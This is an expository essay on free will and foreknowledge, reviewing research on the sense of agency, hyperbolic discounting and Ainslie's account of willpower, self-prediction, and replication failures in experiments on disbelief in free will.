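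The stop signal amounts to a forecast that the person is about to move, and she can make it false by keeping still. The game resembles Scriven's offer to turn his head the opposite way from any prediction, except that here the forecast has to arrive in time. Participants could defy the forecast but couldn't keep the computer from making it. *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2015), a conference report on the experiment, says that participants were unable to win and takes this as a sign that people have very little voluntary control over the brain signals that reveal they are about to move.

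Decisions to hold back may be predictable as well. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let 13 participants choose between pressing a key quickly and briefly delaying, and found that earlier brain activity predicted the decision to delay. Cancelling a movement therefore doesn't show that a person is free of earlier causes. But these experiments test how early someone else can predict a simple action, and people don't seem to feel that they are predictable in this way. People whose brains produce a readiness potential before every movement normally feel that they are the ones moving.

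### The feeling as an inference

The psychologist Daniel Wegner denied that people directly perceive their intentions producing their actions. He thought they infer it, much as they infer causes in the world around them, when three conditions hold:

- Priority: a thought about the action comes shortly before it.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: there is no other obvious cause.

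Wegner held that unconscious processes in the brain cause our actions, and that the feeling of consciously willing them is an illusion. His best-known evidence is an experiment he published with Thalia Wheatley in 1999. A participant and a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on the same board to move a cursor around a picture of small objects from the children's book *I Spy*. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the participant rated how much she had intended each stop. On some rounds the partner forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the object's name through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. She gave higher ratings of intention when she heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when she heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

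People can feel that they intended something another person caused, but this doesn't show that they are usually wrong about what they caused themselves. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, yet people judge most lengths well enough to park a car. The experiment was also unusually confusing, because two people moved one cursor and one of them hid what she was doing. When someone who is alone thinks of picking up a cup and then picks it up, her intention very probably played a part. Even if Wegner is right that the feeling is an inference, the inference may usually be correct. Mylopoulos and Shepherd report that most philosophers see little threat to free will in his results.

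If Wegner's theory is correct, the effect of foreknowledge on the signer will depend on how she got it. If she knows she will sign because she decided to on Sunday, her thought "I'm going to sign" at the table on Friday comes just before the action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. If she knows from a brain scan, the thought still comes first and fits, but the mechanism in the scan may now look like the real cause. Exclusivity then fails, and her feeling of agency should weaken. It need not weaken if she understands that the mechanism includes her own liking for the terms, because her reasons are then part of the cause.

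This assumes that what the signer believes about the causes of her action can change how acting feels. Bayne gives a reason to doubt this. Patients with utilization behavior can't stop themselves from using objects they see, and may put on one pair of sunglasses on top of another. Their actions resemble those of an anarchic hand, but the patients don't disown them. One patient had utilization behavior in his right hand and an anarchic left hand, and only the left hand troubled him. Bayne thinks one could persuade such a patient that the movements of both hands were his own actions, or that neither hand's were, without changing how either felt. If the signer's experience is like this, a brain scan could convince her that she isn't choosing while she still feels that she is.

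### Predicting the effects of an action

Wegner explained the feeling by conscious thoughts. The comparator model, which scientists originally developed to explain how the brain controls movement, relies on processes that people are mostly unaware of. When the signer writes her name, it works like this:

1. She has a goal, such as a line of ink in a certain place. Her brain works out a motor command, which specifies in detail how her hand should move.
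2. A copy of the command is used to predict what she will see and feel if her hand carries it out.
3. Just before she moves, her brain compares the prediction with the goal. If they differ, it works out a new command.
4. As she moves, her brain compares the prediction with what she actually sees and feels. If they match, she experiences the movement as her own. If someone jogs her elbow, they don't match, and the movement feels like something that happened to her.

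The model can explain why a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves, since the prediction would cancel part of the sensation. The sensation weakens less in people with schizophrenia who believe an outside force controls their movements. They also tend to do worse in experiments where people see a distorted picture of a hand movement and have to say whether it is their own.

Mylopoulos and Shepherd think that the model may be a good account of how people control their movements but not of how acting feels. When a tone follows a voluntary action, how much the sensation of the tone weakens depends partly on whether the person believes she caused it, although the prediction from the motor command should be the same either way. It also isn't obvious how finding no error between the prediction and the result could produce a positive feeling of control. Some researchers propose that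 the brain weighs several kinds of evidence, including the motor command, the senses and background knowledge. This proposal fits more of the results, but it may be impossible to prove wrong until someone can say in advance how much each kind of evidence counts.

These theories are hard to test by asking people whether they did something, because the answer is usually too obvious. In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced an indirect measure. Participants pressed a key, which caused a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock like Libet's to report when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. Compared with trials in which only one of the two events happened, they placed the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval seemed shorter than it was. This didn't happen when their finger moved passively. Psychologists call the effect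 intentional binding, and many have used it to measure the sense of agency.

Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding measures the sense of agency. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, cites studies suggesting that binding may come from seeing one event as the cause of another, from being able to predict the second event, or from where people direct their attention. In several studies, binding didn't correlate with how much control people said they had. People also show some binding when they watch someone else act, though less than for their own actions. Mylopoulos and Shepherd point out that participants only judge times, so it is unclear whether binding reflects the feeling that an action is one's own, the feeling of controlling it, or some other part of the experience. In favor of the measure, binding is weaker when someone coerces the participant into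 pressing the key, even though her keypress still causes the result. Something about choosing therefore seems to affect binding, but a change in binding alone is poor evidence of a change in how an action feels.

With these reservations, the experiments bear on foreknowledge because they indicate that people generally feel more in control of an effect when they expected their action to produce it. Distorted or surprising feedback weakens the feeling, and a closer correlation between what people do and what happens strengthens it. Expectation alone can also shift the time at which people think they acted. In a 2008 study by James Moore and Haggard, people who had learned that a tone usually followed their keypress judged the keypress to have happened later, even on trials when no tone came. When tones were less likely, they did this only if they heard one, so part of the shift must have come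 from reinterpreting the keypress after the tone.

People seem to feel more like agents when they can foresee more of the effects of their actions. A pianist who knows exactly what each key will sound like feels more in control than a beginner who is surprised by every chord. These results give no reason to expect that the signer would feel detached from signing if she could foresee everything that would follow from it.

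In the comparator model, an accurate prediction contributes to the feeling of agency only if it comes from the person's own motor command. Suppose someone tells the signer that he is about to take hold of her hand and write her name with it, and then he does. She predicted exactly what her hand would do, but she doesn't feel that she did it. A prediction from her own motor command comes after she has settled on the movement, usually by a fraction of a second. An oracle's forecast comes days before any command, and it concerns whether she will give one at all.

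### Predicting the choice itself

The closest evidence on predicting an action, rather than its effects, comes from a 2010 experiment by Dorit Wenke, Stephen Fleming and Haggard. Participants pressed a left or right key according to which way an arrow pointed. Just before that arrow appeared, a hidden arrow flashed, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. A patch of color appeared after each keypress. Participants felt more control over the color when the hidden arrow had pointed the same way as the visible one, even though they could predict the color no better in those cases.

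The usual explanation is that the matching arrow made it easier to select the right key, and that people experience this ease as control. Mylopoulos and Shepherd mention that the hidden arrow might instead work as a prediction of the action, with people feeling more in control when they do what was predicted. If so, a correct forecast might increase the feeling of agency. But the signer's situation is very different. The participants weren't aware of the hidden arrow, so they had no belief about what they were going to do. They weren't choosing, since the visible arrow indicated which key to press. And they rated their control over a color, not over the keypress or the decision to make it.

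Kong distinguishes the feeling of deciding from the feelings of controlling one's movements and causing external effects, and proposes to measure it separately. She calls it "decision-level agency" and defines it as the experience of originating and committing to one's own decisions or intentions, whether or not one acts on them. For example, someone who silently resolves not to reply to an insult may feel strongly that she decided this, although she hasn't moved and nothing has happened. Kong cites a 2021 study in which people believed that either a movement or a particular thought of theirs set off a sound, and reported about the same amount of agency in both cases.

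She also suggests that the feeling of having decided comes when the brain, after weighing several possible intentions, settles on one and the uncertainty ends. She describes this as successfully forecasting one's own intentions. The account doesn't settle whether foreknowledge would weaken the feeling. If the feeling depends on a forecast of one's intention coming true, the signer should feel her decision strongly, since on Friday she will come to intend what she expected to. If it depends on moving from uncertainty to commitment, a report on Monday may spoil it, because she will no longer be uncertain when she makes up her mind. Ginet made a similar claim about deciding itself in 1962, arguing that it takes a person from uncertainty to knowledge.

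The account allows a way out of the second difficulty, because one can know what one will do without being committed to it. For years before he formed the intention to kill himself, Goldman's reader believed that he would. Likewise, the signer could be certain on Monday that she will sign but still be undecided about whether she wants the job, and she might feel that she has decided when she settles whether she wants it. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do feel this.

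Kong sets out five predictions to test. None is about foreknowledge, but the closest is that people will feel less decision-level agency when they adopt a choice that an AI system has strongly suggested, while their sense of causing the outcome stays the same. She proposes comparing these choices with ones people come up with alone. A forecast might have the same effect, since it also puts an option in people's minds before they choose it. Unlike a suggestion, though, a forecast gives them no reason to think the option is good, only that they will choose it. An experiment could separate the two effects by sealing the forecasts for half the participants, as in MacKay's example, and letting the other half read theirs before choosing. Experiments since 2008 have tried something like this with people who were told that someone could predict their behavior.

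### How open a choice feels

Foreknowledge might also affect how open the options feel while the signer is still weighing them. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2025) reviews philosophical and psychological findings about this feeling of openness. When people deliberate, it usually seems to them that they could choose either option, but "could" may mean several things. It may mean that they could choose differently with everything else the same, which determinism rules out, or that they would choose differently if they wanted to. Or it may mean only that nothing they know or believe excludes either option, as Kapitan understood it.

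If openness just means that the signer doesn't know what she will do, she loses it when she believes a forecast of her choice. If it is the sense that she would refuse if she wanted to, she can know that she will sign and still have that sense. If it is the sense that nothing has yet fixed her choice, she may still have it after a friend's confident guess, but not after a proof based on the state of her brain.

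In 2004, Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues asked 96 students what they meant when they thought, after a hard decision, "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds said they meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their thoughts or desires, while about a third said they meant even if everything had been the same. Most of the students could therefore have known in advance what they would choose and still believed, in the sense they meant, that they could have chosen otherwise. But they were recalling or imagining a decision, and may have described it differently while making it.

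In 2013, Oisín Deery and colleagues asked people how choosing felt while they were making a choice. In one experiment, some participants imagined choosing between two charities, and others made the choice with real money. Those who said it felt as if they could choose either charity read an explanation of determinism and answered questions to check that they had understood it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that if determinism was true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. The average was 5.60 for the imagined choice and 5.78 for the real one, so most of them apparently felt a kind of openness that would be an illusion if determinism were true.

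Honma and colleagues doubt that the results show this. Reading about determinism may have changed how the participants remembered their experience, and they may also have misunderstood determinism. In a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, about 95 percent of people who had passed a simple test on determinism still agreed with at least one statement that confused it with fatalism, the view that there are no alternatives whatever happens. People who make this mistake reason like the sick man who sees no point in calling a doctor, and they may be rejecting fatalism rather than determinism.

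Deery's group also tested whether the feeling of openness is just uncertainty. Participants chose between two buttons, one of which carried a five-cent bonus. Some rated whether determinism conflicted with their feeling that they could press either button, averaging 5.34. Others rated whether, if determinism was true, they had known all along which button carried the bonus, averaging 2.66. This difference suggests that feeling able to choose isn't the same as feeling unsure. But as Honma and colleagues point out, the experimenters asked about the wrong uncertainty. They asked whether participants were unsure which button would pay, while Kapitan's deliberator is unsure which option she will choose. To learn how a forecast would affect the signer's sense that her choice is open, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are of what they are about to choose, and whether choosing feels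 less open to them the surer they are.

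## Self-prediction and willpower: theories since 1992

If the signer foresees her own choices, this might also strengthen or weaken her willpower when the quicker offer arrives on Wednesday. The most directly relevant theory comes from the American psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argued in *Picoeconomics* (1992), *Breakdown of Will* (2001) and later papers that willpower is itself a kind of self-prediction. On his view, a person resists a temptation today because she takes today's choice as a sign of how she will choose on later occasions.

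### Why people give in

The theory starts from the way delay makes a reward less attractive. Economists traditionally assumed that each day of waiting takes away the same proportion of a reward's value. In many experiments with people and animals, though, the value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and then more and more slowly. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the usual formula:

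value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the person is. A curve of this shape predicts that people will change their minds as a reward gets close. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* gives the example of someone who prefers $500 now to $1,000 in a year, but prefers $1,000 in two years to $500 in one year. In some studies, though, about half of the adults made choices about money that fitted the traditional assumption better. Ainslie thinks these adults have learned to compensate for an inborn tendency.

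In this invented example, k is 1 and delays are counted in days. A woman can drink one evening, which is worth 60 to her, or abstain and have a clear head the next day, which is worth 100. Ten days beforehand, the drinks are worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the clear head 100/12, or about 8.3, so she plans to abstain. On the evening itself, the drinks are worth 60 and the clear head 100/2, or 50, so she gives in.

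Now suppose that she has the same choice every five days, and that tonight she thinks about five of these evenings together.

| Evening | Value tonight of drinking | Value tonight of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 5 days | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| In 10 days | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| In 15 days | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| In 20 days | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| All five (rounded) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

Over all five evenings, abstaining is slightly better. She loses 10 by abstaining tonight, but the other four evenings are far enough away that she sees them as she would any distant temptation, and abstaining on those is worth 11 more in total than drinking. Under the traditional assumption, considering the evenings together would make no difference, because whichever option was better on one evening would be better on all of them.

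### Tonight as a test case

She can't decide about all five evenings tonight, since she will have to choose again each time. The plan she would like best is to drink tonight and abstain on the other four evenings, which is worth 93. Ainslie argues that she can't easily believe in that plan. In five days she will be in the same position as tonight, with the same excuse, so if she drinks now she has to expect that she will drink then, which makes tonight a test case for the other evenings.

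He compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The players are the same woman on successive evenings. Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will in Ainslie's theory as "a bargaining situation" among interests that exist at different times and cooperate only partly.

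Whether she does better to abstain tonight depends on how much she can trust herself to abstain later. Suppose that if she drinks tonight, she will drink on the other evenings too. If she abstains tonight, she will abstain on all the others with probability p, and otherwise she will drink on all of them. Drinking tonight is then worth 82.1 and abstaining is worth 72.1 + 11p, so abstaining is better only if p is more than about 0.91. Over ten evenings instead of five, p would need to be only about 0.61, because she would lose more by giving in.

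A small change in her confidence can therefore reverse her choice. Over the five evenings, she abstains if she is 95 percent sure of herself and drinks if she is 85 percent sure. This could explain why one lapse does so much harm. Clinicians have found that people who give in after a period of abstinence often feel suddenly much less able to resist the next time, a pattern known as the abstinence violation effect. It could also explain why people make rules with sharp boundaries. A smoker can allow herself a cigarette on her birthday without losing confidence, because that excuse is available only once a year.

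### If she already knew

Suppose that, like the man in Goldman's story, she finds a book describing her future and reads that she will abstain on the four later evenings whatever she does tonight. Abstaining tonight would then be worth 83 in total and drinking 93. If she reads instead that she will drink on all four, abstaining would be worth 72.1 and drinking 82.1. Drinking is worth 10 more in both cases, just as in the original comparison of 60 with 50. On Ainslie's theory, then, good news about her future would weaken her resistance as much as bad news.

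This depends on the words "whatever she does tonight". Suppose she reads in the book only that she will abstain on all five evenings, and she still believes that if she drank tonight she would go on drinking. Then she has the same reason to abstain as before, and by acting on it she makes the book correct. The later evenings are co-fated with this one, in Chrysippus's sense. But if she had read that she would drink on all five, and believed that abstaining tonight wouldn't save the other four, she would have drunk, and the book would again have been correct. Both forecasts are solutions of P = f(P), and which one comes true may depend on which one she reads.

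Ainslie concludes from this sensitivity to self-prediction that a person's earlier incentives don't determine a unique preference (*"Eyes Open" Self Control*). He holds elsewhere that even she can't tell from those incentives what she will choose. He thinks this uncertainty arguably makes the will feel free. In a 2013 article on addiction, he says that the will's strength and its experienced freedom probably both come from recursive self-prediction, in which a forecast of one's choices feeds back into them. He adds that this is consistent with determinism.

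If he is right, the same foreknowledge could weaken both the signer's willpower and her feeling of freedom. But his claim about the feeling is more speculative than his account of temptation. People also feel free when they choose between things that don't tempt them, such as coffee and water, and those choices don't depend on any bargain with their later selves.

### A sign or a cause

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who explains intentions as parts of plans, objected in the 1990s that Ainslie treats a sign as a cause. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but holding the needle up would not prevent the rain. If tonight's choice only reveals what sort of person the woman is, abstaining gives her evidence that the later evenings will go well but does not make them go any better. She would still gain 10 by drinking, as she would with the book.

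Ainslie replies that tonight's choice also helps cause later ones, because she will remember it. In five days she will look at her record to decide how far she can trust herself, and her answer will affect whether she abstains. Drinking tonight would make her resolution less credible, and so less able to help her next time. The abstinence violation effect is evidence that this happens to some people.

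The reply works only to the extent that one more choice changes what she will later believe. For someone in her first week without alcohol, it may change a great deal. The signer has a twenty-year record, and one more choice would hardly alter it. Foreknowledge from a book could remove the effect entirely. If the woman will still believe the book in five days, she won't need to consult her record, so tonight's choice won't affect her confidence.

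### Policies and resolutions

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives his own explanation of why it can be rational to resist temptation. He describes someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner she prefers to have a second glass just this once. It is puzzling how refusing could be rational, since she now ranks drinking it higher.

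He offers two arguments. The first is that her policy organizes her thought and action over time, while her preference for a second glass concerns only this moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent where she stands. The second is that stable plans are useful, so there is a presumption in favor of keeping to them. A present preference normally overrides that presumption, because otherwise people would be following policies merely for the sake of following them. But if she knows that she would later regret the second glass, and would be glad to have refused it, her present preference no longer overrides the presumption.

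Neither argument requires tonight's glass to affect any other night. The second does rely on a forecast, but of how she will feel rather than what she will do. If she could foresee her regret more vividly, she would have a stronger reason to stop at one glass, so on Bratman's account this kind of knowledge helps willpower.

The philosopher Richard Holton also explains willpower without a bargain between evenings. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he treats a resolution as an intention that a person forms to resist desires she expects to have later. She shows strength of will by not reconsidering the resolution when those desires arise, and weakness of will by revising it too easily. On his account, the woman who drinks would do best not to compare 60 with 50 when the evening comes.

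Ainslie classes this as suppression, which means shutting out the alternatives to what one is doing. He agrees that people need it, for example to keep from reconsidering in mid-air when they jump over a puddle. But he doubts that it can last for weeks, since people will sooner or later ask themselves whether the effort is worthwhile. Holton drew support from experiments in which people who had just used self-control gave up sooner on a second task, as if willpower were a muscle that tires. That support has weakened because later replications found a small effect or none.

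If Holton is right, the signer's foreknowledge need not weaken her resolve, because her resolution to wait for the better job doesn't rely on any prediction about later temptations. But the forecast could still weaken her resolve if it leads her to reconsider whether to wait.

### Choosing for several occasions at once

Ainslie's theory predicts that people will be more patient when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once. Stein and Madden illustrate this with money. At a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.003 per day, a person choosing once between $500 now and $1,000 in a year values the later sum at $477 and takes the $500. If she makes a single choice for three such pairs of payments, spaced a year apart, the smaller payments are worth $895 in total and the larger ones $1,024, so she chooses the larger ones.

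Stein and Madden tested the prediction on 252 adults online, who made imaginary choices about single payments and about series of three and nine. In earlier experiments, a series also added up to more money, which could itself have made people more patient, since people discount large sums less steeply. Stein and Madden instead kept the total at $500 or $1,000 and divided it into installments. People were willing to wait longer for the larger sum when it came in a series, and longest when the series had nine payments. On average, the effect was close to the size the formula predicted, but not close enough to pass a stricter test of whether the two were equivalent.

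This shows that a series changes people's choices when one decision settles all of it. Willpower is harder, because the woman has to choose again each evening. Two studies covered in the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* came closer to her situation. One group of participants chose again at every payment date. A second group did the same, but at the first choice the experimenters suggested that their current choice would mostly predict their later ones. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still. The review found four experiments on bundling, three with positive results, which is little evidence for a general theory of willpower. Ainslie himself says that the effects in short series with small rewards have not been dramatic.

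Thinking about later choices can also make people less patient. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free rental of either an enjoyable but forgettable film or a more demanding one. Of those who thought it was a single choice, 57.5 percent took the forgettable film, compared with 80 percent of those who knew they would choose again the following week. In another experiment, 60 women studying for an MBA chose between gossip magazines and serious ones, and actually chose again a week later. Those who had known about the second choice in advance took gossip magazines 68 percent of the time over the two weeks, compared with 47 percent for those who hadn't.

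Khan and Dhar attribute this to optimism. Of the people they asked, 67 percent predicted they would want a serious magazine the following week, but only 36 percent of a separate group chose one when the week came. People who expect to be good later feel less guilty about indulging now. Students choosing between a large cookie and plain yogurt rated the guilt they would feel about the cookie at 4.60 out of 7 when they expected no other choice, and at 3.16 when they expected to choose again.

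One of their experiments resembles the woman's book. Of the students choosing only once, 47.5 percent took the cookie, compared with 70 percent of those who expected to choose again the next week and 90 percent of those who had learned that they would be given yogurt the next week. The worked example predicts that people will treat tonight as a single choice when the future is fixed, so about half of the last group should have taken the cookie. That 90 percent did suggests that certainty about a virtuous future can do more than remove the stake, and may also work as permission. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters had fixed what these students would get, so the students weren't foreseeing their own choices.

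These results are consistent if the effect of considering later choices depends on how people think those choices are connected to today's. Considering them makes people more patient when they think today's choice predicts the later ones, and less patient when they think they will behave better next time whatever they do today.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Making a prediction can change what a person does. In 1980 Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which a caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48 percent predicted that they would. When another call later made the actual request, about 31 percent agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because people overestimated their willingness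 to help, but making the prediction also made them more likely to do so.

The average effect is much smaller than this. In 2016 Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of whether asking people about their intentions, or asking them to predict their behavior, changes what they do. The questions changed behavior by 0.24 standard deviations, so the average person who answered them did better than about 59 percent of people who didn't. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable actions. In 2015 Angela Rodrigues and colleagues analyzed randomized trials on health behavior and found an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations. They warned that many of the trials were at risk of bias.

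Nobody is sure why asking people to predict their behavior can change it. Wood and colleagues found little support for the main explanations, such as that people want to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. Khan and Dhar did not ask for predictions from the people whose second choice they planned to record, in case predicting influenced them.

In these studies, people moved toward their own predictions, whereas a counterpredictive agent moves away from them. If the signer predicts on Monday that she will hold out on Wednesday, she might therefore become a little more likely to do so. But Sherman's participants were probably predicting that they would do what they thought they ought to do. A forecast based on evidence may be much less flattering to the signer, and may concern something she doesn't want to do.

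### Planning around a foreseen failure

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described such a forecast. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book. It would be best if he agreed and wrote the review, and he could do both, but if he agrees he will keep putting off the writing and never finish. That would be worse than refusing, because if he refused the editor would ask someone else. Jackson and Pargetter held that he should refuse because of what he would actually do if he agreed. Philosophers who take this view are called actualists. Possibilists answer that he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do, and his laziness doesn't excuse him from it.

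In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White asks how someone who expects to fail should decide. Suppose it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know from experience that once you are on the phone you will probably say something cruel. An email would be cold but better than a cruel call. With invented values of 10 for a kind call, 4 for an email and −20 for a cruel call, you should call only if the risk of being cruel is below 20 percent.

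Some philosophers think it is evasive to reason like this. Berislav Marušić holds that when something is up to you, you should decide it by weighing the reasons for and against it, not by looking at evidence about yourself. He relies on Anscombe's distinction between evidence and reasons, which Hieronymi also draws in *Prediction and Decision* (2026). White replies that you can accept full responsibility for what you would say to your mother and still doubt that a resolution you make now would last through the conversation.

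White agrees, however, that some predictions serve as excuses. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre expects to reveal it eventually because he is bad at keeping secrets, so he reveals it now, while it will make him popular. Another man, whose doctor has put him on a diet, expects to give it up before it does any good, so he sees no point in refusing pizza at lunch. Their predictions may be as accurate as yours about the phone call, and simply adding up the expected benefits could favor what they do.

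White's test concerns the reasons for choosing the second-best option. You send the email to avoid hurting your mother, which would also be a reason to make a kind call if you could trust yourself to. Pierre's reason for telling his friend's secret is popularity, which the duty to keep the secret would outweigh if he could trust himself. White argues that an outweighed reason can't regain its force just because Pierre expects to behave badly. If he acted on it, he would be treating his own disloyalty as an opportunity. Telling the secret to cheer someone up would not change this, since loyalty outweighs that too. But he might be justified in telling it now if he would otherwise blurt it out later and do his friend much greater harm.

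The test doesn't rule out every excuse. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full pack because she will probably relapse, and having it would then save her $10. The test allows this reason because saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, yet keeping the cigarettes makes her more likely to smoke them. White is unsure whether this calls for another principle. Patty may already have enough reason to throw the cigarettes away, since doing so improves her chances of quitting, and quitting is worth far more than $10. He is inclined to think that a person trying to do something difficult should give the plan with the best hope of success priority over saving money in case of failure.

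Suppose the signer has no forecast about Friday, but has good evidence that if the recruiter reaches her on Wednesday, she will take the quicker offer. Switching off her phone to protect her chance at the better job would be prudent. If she accepted the quicker offer on Tuesday to get the money a day earlier, she would be using the forecast as an excuse. She can take precautions because her forecast is conditional. If she knew outright that she would take the quicker offer, she would also know that none of her precautions would prevent it, and she could plan only for the consequences.

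## What happens to people told they are predicted or not free: experiments since 2008

Nobody can yet predict important choices reliably, so experimenters can't give people foreknowledge of them, and psychologists have used approximations. Most often they have had people read that free will is an illusion and then observed their behavior. A few have described perfect prediction in a story, or led people to believe that a machine could predict their choices. The signer is in the position of someone whose choice has been predicted, but far more of the evidence comes from the reading experiments.

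### Reading that free will is an illusion

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) gave 30 students a passage from a book by Francis Crick. Half read a passage claiming that free will is an illusion and that most scientists now recognize this. The others read a passage about consciousness that didn't mention free will. The students then did 20 long sums in their heads. The experimenters told them that a computer fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but the computer kept count. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear on 14.0 problems on average, compared with 9.7 for the others.

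In the first experiment, a student who did nothing counted as cheating, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest, as Vohs and Schooler pointed out. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating took some effort. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which all supported free will, all opposed it ("Ultimately, we are biological computers") or all concerned neutral matters such as sugar cane. They then worked on 15 exam problems for a dollar per correct answer. The experimenter made an excuse to leave, and the students marked their own work, shredded it and took their pay from an envelope. In two further conditions, the experimenter marked the work. The students who had read statements against free will and marked their own work took more money than the rest.

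This result is weaker than it first looked. The students who marked their own work came in groups of two to five, and the experimenters knew only how much each group had taken, so one or two greedy students could have raised a group's average. The published analysis had 119 observations, one for each student. Vohs and Schooler later issued corrected statistics with only 72, presumably because students who shared a group average could no longer count separately. The correction raised the probability that differences this large among the five conditions would arise by chance from less than 1 percent to about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. The most important comparison, between the determinism group and everyone else, remained significant.

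### Movement, self-control and agency

Whether people cheat is weak evidence of whether they feel in control, but other researchers soon used the same kind of text to study action itself. In 2011 Davide Rigoni and his colleagues had people read either a passage against free will or a neutral one, then do Libet's task of moving whenever they liked. The readiness potential, the brain activity that builds up before a voluntary movement, was weaker in those who had read the passage against free will, and the difference appeared more than a second before they reported deciding to move. Rigoni's group took this to mean that belief about free will affects an early, unconscious stage of preparing to act. If Schurger and colleagues are right that much of the signal comes from averaging random activity, it is less clear what a weaker signal means.

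In a 2012 study of self-control, Rigoni's group reported that participants who had read a text against free will chose less often to hold back a response they were strongly inclined to make. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing willpower. Still, holding back a quick response takes a fraction of a second, while the signer has to turn down the quicker offer on Wednesday and not regret it on Thursday night.

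In 2014, Margaret Lynn and her colleagues measured the sense of agency in two ways. They asked participants how much control they felt, and they measured intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. Participants who had just read that free will is an illusion showed less binding but reported feeling about as much in control as those who hadn't. Lynn's group concluded that belief about free will influences a feeling of control that people have before they reflect on it. That is possible, but whether binding measures this feeling is disputed, and the participants' own reports are easier to interpret.

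### The replications

In 2015 Embley and colleagues repeated Vohs and Schooler's first experiment and found no effect on cheating. The passage hadn't changed their participants' beliefs about free will either, possibly because Crick's prose is hard to follow. Many Labs 5, a project in which laboratories worked together to retry experiments that had failed to replicate, tested this explanation with 621 participants, some of whom read an easier text. In the results, published in 2020, the groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in both belief in free will and cheating.

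The same year, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues reported five more attempts in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, with 162 to 982 participants in each. They registered their plans for four of the five before collecting data. They had trouble changing people's beliefs reliably and didn't reproduce the original findings on cheating.

If a text doesn't change what people believe, the experiment can't show whether the belief matters. In 2022, Oliver Genschow and his colleagues, including Schooler, combined the results of 145 experiments to examine separately whether the texts change beliefs and whether those beliefs matter. They included 95 unpublished experiments because journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

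| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.06 to +0.13 |
| Antisocial behavior | 23 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 (not significant) | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26 (not significant) | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 (not significant) | 0 |

The texts do weaken belief in free will a little. An effect of −0.29 means that after reading one, the average person's belief in free will was weaker than that of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The evidence that the texts change behavior is much weaker. Small experiments tended to find large effects and large experiments tended to find none, as we would expect if small experiments that found nothing had gone unpublished. When Genschow's group corrected for this, the effects on behavior disappeared.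 The corrections are rough, especially for cheating, conformity and punishment, which few experiments had tested.

Genschow's group also looked at 49 significant results on outcomes ranging from gratitude to prejudice. If an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than ones just under the usual significance threshold. They were slightly more common, but in the main analysis the excess was no longer significant when the group left out the single strongest result. The effect on antisocial behavior was also no larger in experiments where the text had clearly changed people's beliefs (0.30) than in the rest (0.37).

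Genschow's group didn't report a separate result for self-control, and there were too few experiments on brain activity before movement or on feelings of alienation to combine. The findings of Rigoni's and Lynn's groups therefore remain largely untested. One reason for caution is that in 2020 Eben and colleagues failed to replicate a related 2013 result of Rigoni's about how people react to their own mistakes. Genschow's group stress that their failure to find effects on behavior doesn't prove that there are none.

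### What a short text can test

Reading a passage for a few minutes is a weak way to change a lifelong belief. The effect on belief in free will was −0.38 when experimenters measured it right after the reading and −0.21 when they measured it at the end of the session. The effect was largest, at −0.79, in experiments that combined a text with a series of statements. People who come to doubt free will over several years might change in ways that experimenters couldn't observe in a laboratory session.

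The text may also change something other than the intended belief. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects* (2023) lists several ways this research can go wrong. Readers may find the text unconvincing, misunderstand it, or think it has nothing to do with them. They may say they believe less in free will because they think the experimenter wants that answer. They may also come to believe in fatalism, and one author criticized Vohs and Schooler's materials for this in 2013.

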